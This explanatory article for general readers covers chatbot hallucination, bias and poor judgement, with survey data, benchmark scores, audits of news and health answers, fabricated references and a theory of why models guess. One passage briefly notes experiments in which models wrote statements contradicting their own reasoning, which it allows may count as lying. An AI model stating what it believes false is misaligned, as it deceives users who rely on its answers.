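# Hallucination, Bias and Lack of Judgement in Chatbots: What Non-Expert Users Need to Understand

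## How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot is a program that answers in conversation by generating text with a language model, a system that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude write fluently on almost any subject, but their writing does not reveal their limits. They sometimes present a plausible falsehood as fact, which researchers call hallucination. Their answers can also show bias, a systematic tilt towards, for instance, one country's circumstances or one group's views. And they often lack judgement, the ability to see what matters in a particular case and act on it. These limits matter most for non-expert users, who have no technical training in AI and usually also lack expertise in the subject they are asking about.

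### Who uses chatbots, and for what

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 5,119 US adults whether they ever use a chatbot, and 49% said yes. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which Pew published in June, compares this with 33% in 2024. In 2024 Pew instead asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, which also counts those who tried one and stopped, so use has probably grown a little more than these figures show. Now 24% of adults use a chatbot every day. Use falls with age, from 66% of adults under 30 to 23% of those aged 65 and over, and rises with income.

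Looking things up is the most common purpose. Gottfried and colleagues also asked about several others:

| Purpose | Share of all US adults | Share of chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 42% | 86% |
| Tasks at work (employed people only) | 38% | 63% |
| Fun or entertainment | 25% | 51% |
| Creating or editing images or videos | 24% | 48% |
| Medical advice | 20% | 42% |
| Diet and fitness information | 20% | 40% |
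| News | 13% | 27% |
| Emotional support or advice | 10% | 20% |

Some people encounter the same technology without opening a chatbot, through the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. Six in ten adults read these summaries, and another one in ten are not sure whether they do.

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew survey of 3,488 adults in June, found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, 20% to understand lab results and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. The 34% is well above the 20% in the table, probably because the question was broader. Someone who asks what a blood value means may not think of that as medical advice. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier,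 2026) reported that 29% of adults polled in May by KFF, a health policy research organisation, turn to AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in 2024.

In the Pew survey, 47% of people who use chatbots for health information call it extremely or very helpful, and 48% call it somewhat helpful. These ratings measure satisfaction rather than accuracy, because most people who ask a chatbot about a symptom cannot tell whether the answer was right. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 44% of college graduates use chatbots for health, compared with 23% of people who went no further than high school. Even well-educated users are usually not experts in interpreting their own lab results.

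### How a company trains the model

The process of producing an answer begins with pretraining, long before a user asks a question. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, developers collect and clean a very large amount of text, much of it from the internet. They then feed it to the model for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

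During pretraining, the model repeatedly tries to predict the next word in a text. OpenAI's help page *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of an unfinished sentence, "Instead of turning left, she turned". At first the model's predictions are close to random. After each attempt, the training software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the large set of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next word a little more probable. After training on a vast number of sentences, the model gives "right" a high probability here, "around" and "back" lower ones, and most other words almost none. The units it predicts, called tokens, are often parts of words or punctuation marks, but thinking of them as words leaves out nothing important.

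Predicting the next word of a court ruling or a chemistry textbook takes more than grammar, so the weights also come to reflect a great deal about the world, though not as stored records. OpenAI describes its models as "learning machines, not databases", and its help page compares them to a teacher who can explain a subject after long study without reciting the books. Models can sometimes repeat passages from their training text, however, and OpenAI removes duplicate passages to reduce that risk. Still, when a user asks about tenancy law, a model without web search cannot look up the statute and must rely on weights shaped by statutes, law firms' websites, forum posts and blogs.

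A model fresh from pretraining continues text rather than answering questions. Given a tenant's question, it might well produce another tenant's question, because that is what often comes next on a web forum. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant by training it further on examples of good answers, and then on human ratings. *Ask ChatGPT* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025), a review written for ordinary users, explains that people compare answers and mark which they prefer, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and its scores then reward or penalise the chatbot's answers during training. In an early account of the method, OpenAI explained that its reviewers follow company guidelines, which cover only a few categories of request because nobody can foresee every question. The model has to generalise from the reviewers' ratings to other requests.

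For mathematics and computer code, developers can also reward answers that an automatic check shows to be correct. Advice to a tenant is much harder to check that way, so the opinion of raters, or of models that imitate raters, is likely to count for more. The Gradient Institute's *The Everyday Guide to Using AI Safely* (2026) gives a common description of generative AI, that it optimises for "what words fit together, not what is true or helpful". This is a fair description of pretraining, but post-training also pushes the model towards answers that people find helpful and, where answers can be checked, towards correct ones.

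Because training ends on some date, the model has a knowledge cutoff, and its weights reflect nothing that people wrote after it. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives June 2026 as the cutoff for all four of its current models. Older models that are still in use have much earlier cutoffs. In mid-2026, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* listed cutoffs from January 2026 for the newest models to August 2023 for the oldest. If a parliament changed its tenancy law in September 2026, a current Claude model working from its weights alone would describe the old law, and the description would read exactly like a correct one.

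### From the question to the answer

Suppose a user types: "My landlord kept my deposit. What can I do?" The model receives a good deal more than these nine words.

A text that the user never sees, known as a system prompt, comes before them and contains the company's standing instructions. Anthropic explains in *System prompts* that its apps place such a text at the start of every conversation to supply current information and encourage certain behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (2026), published in September for the predecessor of its current top model, contains several lines that would affect the answer the tenant gets. On legal questions, Claude should give people the facts they need to decide for themselves, mention that it is not a lawyer, and keep caveats brief. When a question is ambiguous, it should try to answer before asking for clarification.

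The same text partly makes up for the knowledge cutoff. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a passage that gives the model its cutoff and today's date, so that it can tell users when a question concerns the period between them. Companies also add news to the instructions. In August Willison (2026) reproduced a notice from the instructions for another model, Claude Opus 5, about an episode in June, when US export controls led Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for nearly three weeks. Without the notice, the model could have denied that the suspension happened, because its training text ended earlier.

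Outsiders can read only some of these instructions. Anthropic publishes the version it uses in some chats with web search turned off, but not the other versions. When Willison asked Claude about a rule missing from the published text, Claude said the rule came from extra blocks that cover memory, web search and other functions. A chatbot's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but this one fits what Anthropic acknowledges.

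The conversation so far comes next. The model's weights do not change as people talk to it, so the program resends the earlier messages each time the user writes a new one. If the tenant mentioned living in Leeds three messages ago, the model receives that fact, but if the tenant mentioned it last month in another chat, the model receives it only if the app has a memory function and the user has left it on. The model lacks all other details of the situation, such as the lease, the state of the flat and the date the tenant moved out, until somebody types them in.

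The chatbot may then search the web. The model writes a query, a search tool runs it, and the program adds text from the pages it finds to the model's input. Search can bring in a law that changed last week, but also a page about the wrong country. The model still reads the pages and writes the answer in the same way as before. In Claude, users can turn web search on or off. With search off, the model uses only its weights and the conversation.

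Many current models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which developers call reasoning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered at once gave a sugar cube as its answer, followed by a line-by-line explanation of why this fitted. A reasoning model listed a pencil and a candle, ruled out both, and then gave the answer as a coffee bean. The extra steps help most in mathematics, coding and science, where a model can break a problem into parts. They can also drift off the point or become repetitive.

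Finally, the model generates the answer piece by piece. It calculates a probability for every possible next word, and the program picks one partly at random. The program adds that word to the text, and the model uses the extended text to predict the next word. This repeats until the model produces a special marker that means the answer is finished.

The random element is one reason the same question can get different answers. Suppose the model has written "Your landlord must return the deposit within", and gives "30 days" a probability of 50%, "14 days" 30% and "21 days" 20%. Three people who ask the same question could then read three different deadlines, each stated with equal confidence. The model continues from whichever deadline it has written, so after "14 days" it may go on to tell the tenant that the landlord is already late. Answers can also differ because users have different models,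 different remembered facts or different search results.

### One question, three limits

The strongest current models can do work that few people could. Anthropic's announcement of its top model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, describes engineering projects that the model runs for days while coordinating hundreds of other AI agents. Leading models were already scoring above 90% on undergraduate-level exams in subjects from chemistry to law by the time the *International AI Safety Report 2026* was published.

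The tenant's question is easier than most of that, and a chatbot may answer it well. It can also fail in three ways, the first of which is hallucination. The answer may give a legal deadline that does not exist, perhaps with the section number of an invented statute. The sentence reads like a correct one because the model has learned the form from thousands of real legal texts. Training also leaves models inclined to guess at the content, for separate reasons.

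Bias would produce a different error. The tenant in Leeds did not name a country, and if American pages dominate the English-language text about deposits, the most probable answer is an American one. That answer may recommend a demand letter followed by small claims court. The tenant would then not learn that landlords in England must normally protect a deposit through an approved scheme, and that these schemes settle disputes free of charge. Every statement in the answer could be true of some American state and still mislead the tenant, who could not tell this kind of error from an invented deadline.

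A human adviser would probably avoid both mistakes by asking where the tenant lives. A chatbot shows the third limit, a lack of judgement, when it fails to ask such questions. The tenant's nine-word question leaves out the country, the reason the landlord gave, and whether a deadline is close. Anthropic's instruction to attempt an answer before asking for clarification suits most everyday questions, where a string of follow-up questions would annoy people, but it could harm a tenant with three days left to file a claim. That tenant would miss the deadline by following an answer that sensibly suggested writing to the landlord and waiting two weeks for a reply, even if it named the right country and law and contained no false statement.

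## What counts as a hallucination, and how often users meet one

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a chatbot presents as fact, such as an invented deadline in its answer to the tenant. This definition excludes a statute made up for a short story, which is not presented as fact, and garbled text, which is not plausible. It also excludes a guess such as "I am not certain, but it may be 14 days", because the stated uncertainty gives the tenant a reason to check.

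In the 2000s, computer vision researchers used "hallucination" approvingly to describe software adding plausible detail to a blurred picture of a face. In 2017, Google researchers applied the word to translation systems that produced sentences unrelated to the original text. When Meta released the chatbot BlenderBot 2 in 2021, the company warned that it might hallucinate, or make "confident statements that are not true". The Cambridge Dictionary added this sense in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT made the problem familiar to the public.

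### False about the world, or false about a document

Suppose the tenant uploads the lease and asks how much notice it requires. The lease requires two months, but the chatbot answers one month, perhaps because most leases in its training text required that. One month might be legal, but the answer misstates the lease, which researchers call a failure of faithfulness. The invented deadline misstated the law, which they call a failure of factuality. The tenant can check the notice period by reading one clause of the lease, but needs an outside source to check the deadline.

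An answer can also be factually correct but misrepresent the document it describes. If the lease cites a repealed statute and the chatbot's summary silently replaces it with the current one, the summary gives the right law. But a tenant who wants to show that the landlord used an outdated form needs to know what the lease says.

Air Canada's support chatbot made an error of this kind when it told a customer that travellers could claim a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. The airline's policy ruled out claims after booking. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages and rejected its defence that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

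Testers usually measure the two failures separately. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tests faithfulness with 120 legal tasks in which AI agents draft documents from case files. Judges compare each draft with the files, and a draft with even one material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. Lawyers might find that rule reasonable, since one false statement about the evidence can spoil an otherwise good brief.

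### Errors that look the same on the screen

The definition goes by the result and ignores the cause. This suits users, who see only the sentence, but it groups together errors that arise in different ways:

| Error | What the tenant reads | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | A deadline that no law has ever set | The model fills a gap in its knowledge with a likely number |
| Outdated fact | Last year's deadline | The law changed after the model's training ended |
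| Repeated source error | A wrong deadline from a landlord's blog | A person made the mistake, and the model learned it or found it by searching |
| Misread document | One month's notice, where the lease requires two | The model writes what leases usually contain |

Some researchers use "hallucination" only for inventions and misread documents, because the other two errors were already in the text the model used. Under the broader definition, all four count because the tenant reads a falsehood as fact in each case. The remedy still depends on the cause. A web search can correct last year's deadline, but it can also lead the model to the mistaken blog. Inventions have separate causes in how companies train and test their models.

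A hallucination differs from a lie, which is a statement the speaker believes is false and makes in order to deceive. A chatbot that invents a deadline usually isn't withholding a more accurate one. In some experiments, models have written things that contradicted their own reasoning, and "lie" may be a fair word for those cases, but deception isn't needed to explain an ordinary wrong answer.

Bixonimania is harder to classify. In 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg invented this eye condition, which supposedly made the eyes sore and darkened the skin around them, and was supposedly caused by blue light from screens. The team described it in a blog post and then in two papers on a preprint server, where researchers post work before other experts have reviewed it. They planted clues that any attentive reader would catch. The ending "-mania" is used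 for psychiatric conditions, the lead author worked at a university that does not exist, and the acknowledgements listed a professor at Starfleet Academy and funding from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation.

Chatbots still described the disease as real. Microsoft Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini said that too much blue light causes it. By 2026, chatbots were suggesting it to people who had only listed the symptoms.

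The chatbots were repeating what people had written about the disease, not inventing it. A paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal, also cited one of the preprints, and the journal retracted that paper in March 2026. Bixonimania is therefore best described as a repeated source error, made worse by poor judgement, since the preprints themselves contained clues to the hoax. The result for a person with sore eyes was the same as if a chatbot had made the disease up. But having a known source may have made the error easier to correct than, say, a deadline that a model makes up for one tenant, which nobody can publish a correction to. Several chatbots began to give corrected answers after *Nature* described the experiment in April 2026, perhaps because new text about the hoax outweighed the old.

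Chatbots can also overstate findings when they summarise science. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee checked 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles, written by ten language models, for conclusions broader than those in the original. For example, a summary might say that a treatment "is effective" for patients in general when the original said it "was effective" in one group. Three of the models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, overstated the findings in 26% to 73% of cases. Where human experts had also written summaries, the models' versions were nearly five times as likely to contain a broad generalisation. Instructing the models to be accurate did not solve the problem. All ten models are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

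A summary of a drug trial can overstate the findings without inventing any detail, and the overstated claim may even be true, since the drug could turn out to work for everyone. The summary is still a hallucination about the document if it credits the researchers with a conclusion they did not draw. "The trial shows that the drug helps older people" is false if the trial enrolled nobody over 60. "The drug helps older people", with no mention of the trial, is an unsupported claim that a test comparing single statements with known facts would probably miss.

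### The rival words

Many specialists dislike the word hallucination because it means perceiving something that is not there, and a language model perceives nothing. The computer scientist Mary Shaw objects that the word presents plain errors as quirks of a machine with human traits. Other critics add that it helps companies avoid responsibility, because people don't blame patients for their symptoms. The word can also suggest an occasional malfunction, although a model produces true and false sentences by the same process. Its great advantage is that people already know it, so a user who reads a warning about hallucinations can look the word up and find relevant advice.

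"Confabulation" is a medical term for when patients with damaged memories fill the gaps with false recollections and believe them. The term fits an invented deadline better, because it involves a gap and no intention to deceive. It fits a misread lease less well, and bixonimania hardly at all. It still compares the program to a person who remembers and believes, and most people outside medicine would need it explained.

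In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater prefer the word "bullshit" to "hallucination". They use the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between a liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to lead people away from it, and a bullshitter, who does not care whether a statement is true. They call it soft bullshit when there is only this indifference, and hard bullshit when the speaker also intends to mislead people about what they are doing. They argue that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, which would mean that even its true statements are true by accident.

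The argument explains well why a chatbot's false sentences read exactly like its true ones, but "bullshit" has two weaknesses as a replacement for "hallucination". It describes how a statement was produced, so it covers true statements as well as the false ones that users need to find. The charge of indifference to truth also fits a model fresh from pretraining better than one that developers have since rewarded for correct answers. Some current models nearly always decline to answer when they lack a fact, while others guess more than half the time. Hicks, Humphries and Slater could reply that training has changed what such a model writes without making it care about anything. The dispute then depends on whether concern for the truth is a matter of behaviour or of something behind it, which counting wrong answers cannot settle.

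Plainer words avoid these problems but have drawbacks of their own. "Fabrication" suits an invented statute but suggests that someone is to blame. "Error" is accurate, but it also covers arithmetic slips and misspellings, and it doesn't convey that the mistake may include a section number and a date. "Undesirable output", which the linguist Emily Bender and the researcher Nanna Inie proposed in 2026, also covers insults and bad recipes. "Hallucination" is still the most useful word for the falsehoods that users need to look out for, provided they do not take it as a description of what happens inside the machine.

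### How one test measures guessing

AA-Omniscience measures how often models guess when they do not know a fact. The original version (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025) had 6,000 questions derived from academic and industry sources. The questions cover 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The current version, which Artificial Analysis introduced in October 2026, has 3,000 questions. Models answer in their own words and cannot search the web.

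On an ordinary exam, a wrong answer scores no worse than a blank, so a guess can only help. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which announces a test of the same name, says this kind of marking encourages models to attempt every question. The test instead adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for an incorrect answer, and gives nothing when the model declines to answer. A model with a 30% chance of being right would lose 0.4 points on average by answering (0.3 − 0.7), so it should decline. Answering raises the average score only when that chance is above 50%. The net score runs from −100, if every answer is wrong, to 100, if every answer is right.

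The hallucination rate is a separate figure. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as:

hallucination rate = incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted)

This formula excludes the questions the model answered correctly. It gives the share of the remaining questions on which the model stated something wrong.

Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum reasoning effort, leads the test with 79% correct and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so the model answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly. It abstained or was partly right on the other 9%. The hallucination rate is the share of incorrect answers among the questions a model did not get right. Here that is 12 divided by 21, or about 57%. Because the published scores are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51%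 to 63%.

Two Google models behave very differently. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), an article from October, gives Carbon a hallucination rate of 11% and Argon one of 4%. The same subtraction shows what happened on every 100 questions:

| Model and effort setting | Correct | Incorrect | Partly correct or not attempted | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
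| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum) | 79 | about 12 | about 9 | 67 | about 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 4 to 5 | 37 to 38 | 54 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | about 2 | about 50 | 46 | 4% |

Fable 5.2 gave 31 more correct answers than Argon, and about ten more false ones. If we leave out partly correct answers, 13% of Fable 5.2's definite answers were wrong (12 of 91), compared with 4% of Argon's (2 of 50). An expert who would spot most of the false answers might well prefer Fable 5.2. Someone asking about a drug interaction who could not spot them might be better off with a model that more often responds with "I don't know".

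A low rate does not show that a model knows much. The third-lowest rate on the test, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that presumably declines many questions. A model that knows more does not always have a low rate either. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 on the older version in September, and the model answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, a record at the time and slightly more than Fable 5's 65.4%. But its hallucination rate was also higher, at 72.6% compared with 63.6% for Fable 5, and the two changes cancelled out in the net score.

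Hallucination rates for OpenAI's models have fallen and then risen. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate at maximum effort fell from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose modestly. On the current version of the test, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50%. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a higher rate of 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), although only Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly than it did.

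### Why the rate is not the chance of a false answer

Reports often misinterpret these figures. Voss (2026) wrote in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that the model hallucinates 4.2% of the time. But the rate covers only the questions the model did not answer correctly. The model answered at least 45% correctly, so the 4.2% applies to at most 55 questions in every 100, and the model gave a false answer to about two of them. The same misreading is much more alarming when the rate is high. A reader who took Fable 5.2's 57% as the share of false answers would expect 57 false answers in every 100 questions instead of 12.

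*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* wrongly describes the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all answers. It reports that Gemini 3 Pro got 54% of answers correct and had a hallucination rate of 88%, but correct and wrong answers can't add up to 142% of all answers. The proper formula divides wrong answers by the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly. Gemini 3 Pro missed 46% of the questions and gave wrong answers to 88% of those, so it answered about 40 in every 100 questions falsely.

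Even the correct figure for the share of false answers, 12% for Fable 5.2, applies only to this set of questions. The testers chose difficult ones. For the current version, they also removed questions that had become too easy to show differences between the models, and most scores fell although the models had not changed. Easy questions, such as ones about capital cities and boiling points, would have raised the scores.

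What a user can expect depends on how often the model lacks the answer:

share of false answers = share of questions the model does not get right × hallucination rate

On the test, about 12% of Fable 5.2's answers were false (21% × 57%). Suppose a user asks mostly about cooking and famous novels, and the model gets 98% of the questions right. With the same hallucination rate, about 1% of the answers would be false (2% × 57%). If another user asks about the history of a small village, and the model gets half the questions right, about 28% would be false. The figures for these two users are illustrations, since nobody knows the true ones, and how often a model guesses may also vary with the subject.

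Everyday answers are also longer. A question on the test asks for one fact, while advice on a deposit may contain 30 claims. If each claim had a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 30 were right would be 0.99 to the power of 30, or about 74%. About one answer in four would contain at least one error.

The rate also varies between versions of the same model. Carbon's is 11% at high effort but 4% at medium effort, and many users never learn which setting their app has chosen. Some scores for Anthropic's top models also include answers by another model. Artificial Analysis (2026) explained in June that, on about 8% of tasks across its main set of tests, a safety filter passed questions for Fable 5 to an older Claude model. AA-Omniscience also bans web search, so it tests memory, which is only part of what most chatbots now use to answer questions.

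### What people have received from chatbots

To learn what users receive from chatbots, researchers have to collect and assess whole answers. The largest such study of news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists assessed about 3,000 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

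The 45% covers much more than falsehoods, although journalists and politicians have often quoted it as the share of answers that were false. The most common fault was in sourcing, where 31% of the answers had serious problems such as a missing or misleading attribution. The figure closest to hallucination is the 20% of answers with major accuracy problems, which included invented details and outdated facts. Some answers still named Francis as pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him in May. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, about twice the share of any other assistant, mainly because of its sourcing. The broadcasters had asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' own material where possible, which probably made attribution faults more frequent than in ordinary use.

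For an audit in *BMJ Open* (2026), researchers in February 2025 put 50 health questions to each of five chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, Grok and DeepSeek. The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. The researchers judged 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic, meaning that someone who followed them without professional advice might choose a useless treatment or come to harm. They rated 30% of all answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. The chatbots declined to answer only twice.

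The researchers in the health audit chose many questions that invite misinformation, to put the chatbots under strain, so we can't conclude that half of all health answers are problematic. A chatbot will probably give a good answer to someone who asks what a normal resting pulse is. The audit explored riskier questions, like which alternative clinic can cure a cancer. As in the news study, an answer can be problematic even if every sentence in it is true. For example, it can mislead a patient by giving an unproven treatment as much space as a proven one.

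In August 2025, OpenAI tested its GPT-5 models on a sample of user conversations that represented ordinary use of ChatGPT. The models could search the web, and another AI model checked the claims in their answers. GPT-5 made at least one major factual error in 11.6% of its answers, and in 4.8% when it reasoned first. The older GPT-4o did so in 20.6%. OpenAI was testing its own product, and an automatic checker can miss errors. Still, these figures are better evidence about routine questions than the results of either audit, because the requests came from users and were not chosen for their difficulty.

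By December 2026 all three sets of answers are more than a year old, and current models probably do better on the same questions. In November 2025 the best models scored slightly above zero on AA-Omniscience, and all but three of the models tested gave more wrong answers than right ones. Fable 5.2 now scores 67 on a harder set. Most of this progress comes from greater knowledge, which leaves fewer questions to guess at, rather than from models abstaining more often when they lack an answer. Users of a good current chatbot should therefore meet fewer hallucinations than in 2025, but those they meet will tend to concern obscure facts, where errors are hardest for them to notice.

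### Fabricated references

Chatbots invent references particularly easily. A reference has a fixed form, with authors, a year, a title, a journal and page numbers, and a model can predict likely text for each part. An invented reference may include the surnames of real specialists and a journal that publishes on the subject, even though the article does not exist.

Soon after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, the data scientist Teresa Kubacka made up a physical phenomenon, the "cycloidal inverted electromagnon", and asked the chatbot about it. ChatGPT explained the phenomenon and gave citations so plausible that Kubacka checked whether it might be real.

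William Walters and Esther Wilder counted invented references in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023). They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short papers on 42 topics, then looked up the 636 works cited. GPT-3.5 had made up 55% of its references, and GPT-4 18%. Among the references to real works, 43% of those from GPT-3.5 and 24% of those from GPT-4 contained substantive mistakes, such as a wrong volume number or date. A reader may need ten minutes in a library catalogue to sort out a mistake of that kind, but can spend much longer looking for an invented article, because it is hard to be sure that something does not exist.

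The *BMJ Open* audit suggests that chatbots were still giving inaccurate references in early 2025. Researchers asked each of the five chatbots for references on each of the five topics, and none of the 25 lists was fully accurate. One wrong date was enough to fail a list of ten, so most of the references may have been real, but every list needed checking before it could be used in an essay or a complaint to a hospital.

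Professionals have also failed to catch invented references. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte delivered an A$440,000 report to the Australian government that cited nonexistent academic works and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report and agreed to refund part of the fee. Lawyers in several countries have submitted invented court cases to judges. These professionals could have looked up every reference, and an ordinary user who sees a neat list of sources at the end of an answer has even less reason to suspect a problem.

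### What web search changes

Search helps most with outdated facts, such as a tenancy law that has changed since the model's training ended. It also helps with obscure facts the model never learned, and it gives the user links to open. A chatbot that takes an article's details from a page it has just found is much less likely to invent them.

However, the chatbot has to run a search, and it has to search for the right thing. The assistants in the European news study could all search the web, but some still named the wrong pope. A model that already has a confident answer from its training may not look for another. It also needs some knowledge to write a useful query. When Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, it gave the example of a programmer who asks about "MCP". The programmer almost certainly means the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other programs,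 but a model without that information may search for "Multi Client Persistence". The tenant's chatbot could fail in the same way by searching for "security deposit law", an American phrase, and finding American pages.

A chatbot that searches the web can misread the pages it finds. It may cite the wrong page for a sentence, or combine two rules into one that neither page contains. In *AI Search Has A Citation Problem* (2025), Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 requests incorrectly. More than half of the answers from Gemini and Grok 3 contained invented or broken web addresses. The task was unusual, an ordinary search engine could often do it from the same excerpt, and the tools date from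 early 2025. But the results show that a chatbot with web access can still make up an address.

The pages a chatbot finds may also be wrong. A chatbot searching for bixonimania in 2024 would have found a blog post and two papers, all by the people who had invented the disease. It could have summarised them faithfully and given working links. If the person with sore eyes had opened one, they would have found the diagnosis confirmed.

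## Why chatbots guess when they do not know

In November 2025, researchers asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude an investment fund traded in New York, and DeepSeek "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, though no hoax was behind them. None of the chatbots replied that it did not know, or asked where the user had seen the letters.

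In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues use this example to introduce a two-part explanation. Pretraining leaves a model with gaps that it fills with likely text, even if every sentence it learned from was true. The tests that companies use to compare models then reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Three of the four authors work or have worked for OpenAI, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, is at the Georgia Institute of Technology. OpenAI has an interest in how people explain its product's false answers. That matters little for the proofs, which anyone can check, but more for the argument about what should change and who should change it.

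### Errors from error-free text

A model that learns from false sentences will repeat some of them. But Kalai and colleagues show that even a model trained on text with no falsehoods would write false statements about facts that follow no pattern.

Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares this with sorting photographs of pets. A computer can learn to separate cats from dogs because cats look like one another. It could never learn to sort the photographs by the animals' birthdays, however many labelled examples it had, because nothing in a picture shows when the animal was born.

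The proof connects writing with a simpler task, answering yes or no to the question "Is this valid?" Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid ones from the training text and half of them plausible errors picked at random. A language model can sort this pile, because it gives every statement a probability. Statements above a certain cut-off count as valid, and the rest count as errors. The cut-off is 1 divided by the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any model:

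share of false statements it writes ≥ 2 × share of the pile it sorts wrongly − two corrections

The factor of two arises because valid statements and errors each make up half of the pile. One correction is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors, which is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The other measures the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. Pretraining tends to keep this correction small too, because a model predicts text less well when its probabilities are too high or too low, so training adjusts them.

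A birthday that the model has never seen shows how the formula works. One date is right and 364 are wrong. The model has no information about which is right, so it gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model sorts every date as an error, including the right one, which makes up the valid half of the pile. The model therefore sorts half the pile wrongly. Twice one half is 1, and subtracting the correction of 1/364 and the calibration correction, which is zero here, leaves a minimum error rate of 99.7%. A model that named a date at random would also be wrong 99.7% of the time (364 times in 365).

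*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower bound on error rates that applies to any system trained to fit the patterns of a large body of text, regardless of the order in which it writes. Many people blame hallucination on models writing one word after another, since a model that has begun "She was born on" has to continue with something. An earlier version of the paper notes that human speakers also produce one word at a time.

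### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a model will lack a fact by counting the facts that appear exactly once in its training text. The method goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them were the only one of their species on the list, roughly 20% of the next birds will probably belong to species not yet recorded. In the same way, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has just finished pretraining should give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays.

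The model may still remember every birthday it has read only once. Those birthdays matter because their number indicates how many others the text leaves out. The exact theorem also subtracts small corrections, which would lower the 20% to about 19% for a well-calibrated model with a billion training examples. According to Kalai and colleagues, later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the relationship.

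By contrast, models rarely get country capitals wrong. The training text includes Paris as the capital of France many times, and hardly any capital appears only once, so the theorem gives no reason to expect errors. The same applies to the birthday of someone as famous as Einstein, but not to that of someone whose only public trace is an obituary. English deposit law is probably closer to the capitals, because so many websites repeat it. A model is more likely to be wrong about a rule that appears only in the minutes of one town's council meeting.

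The theorem about one-off facts does not explain invented references well. Most published articles appear in several places, such as the author's website, a CV and other articles' reference lists, so few should be one-off facts. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. That is plausible, but the theorem does not predict it, so one of the best-known kinds of hallucination needs a separate explanation.

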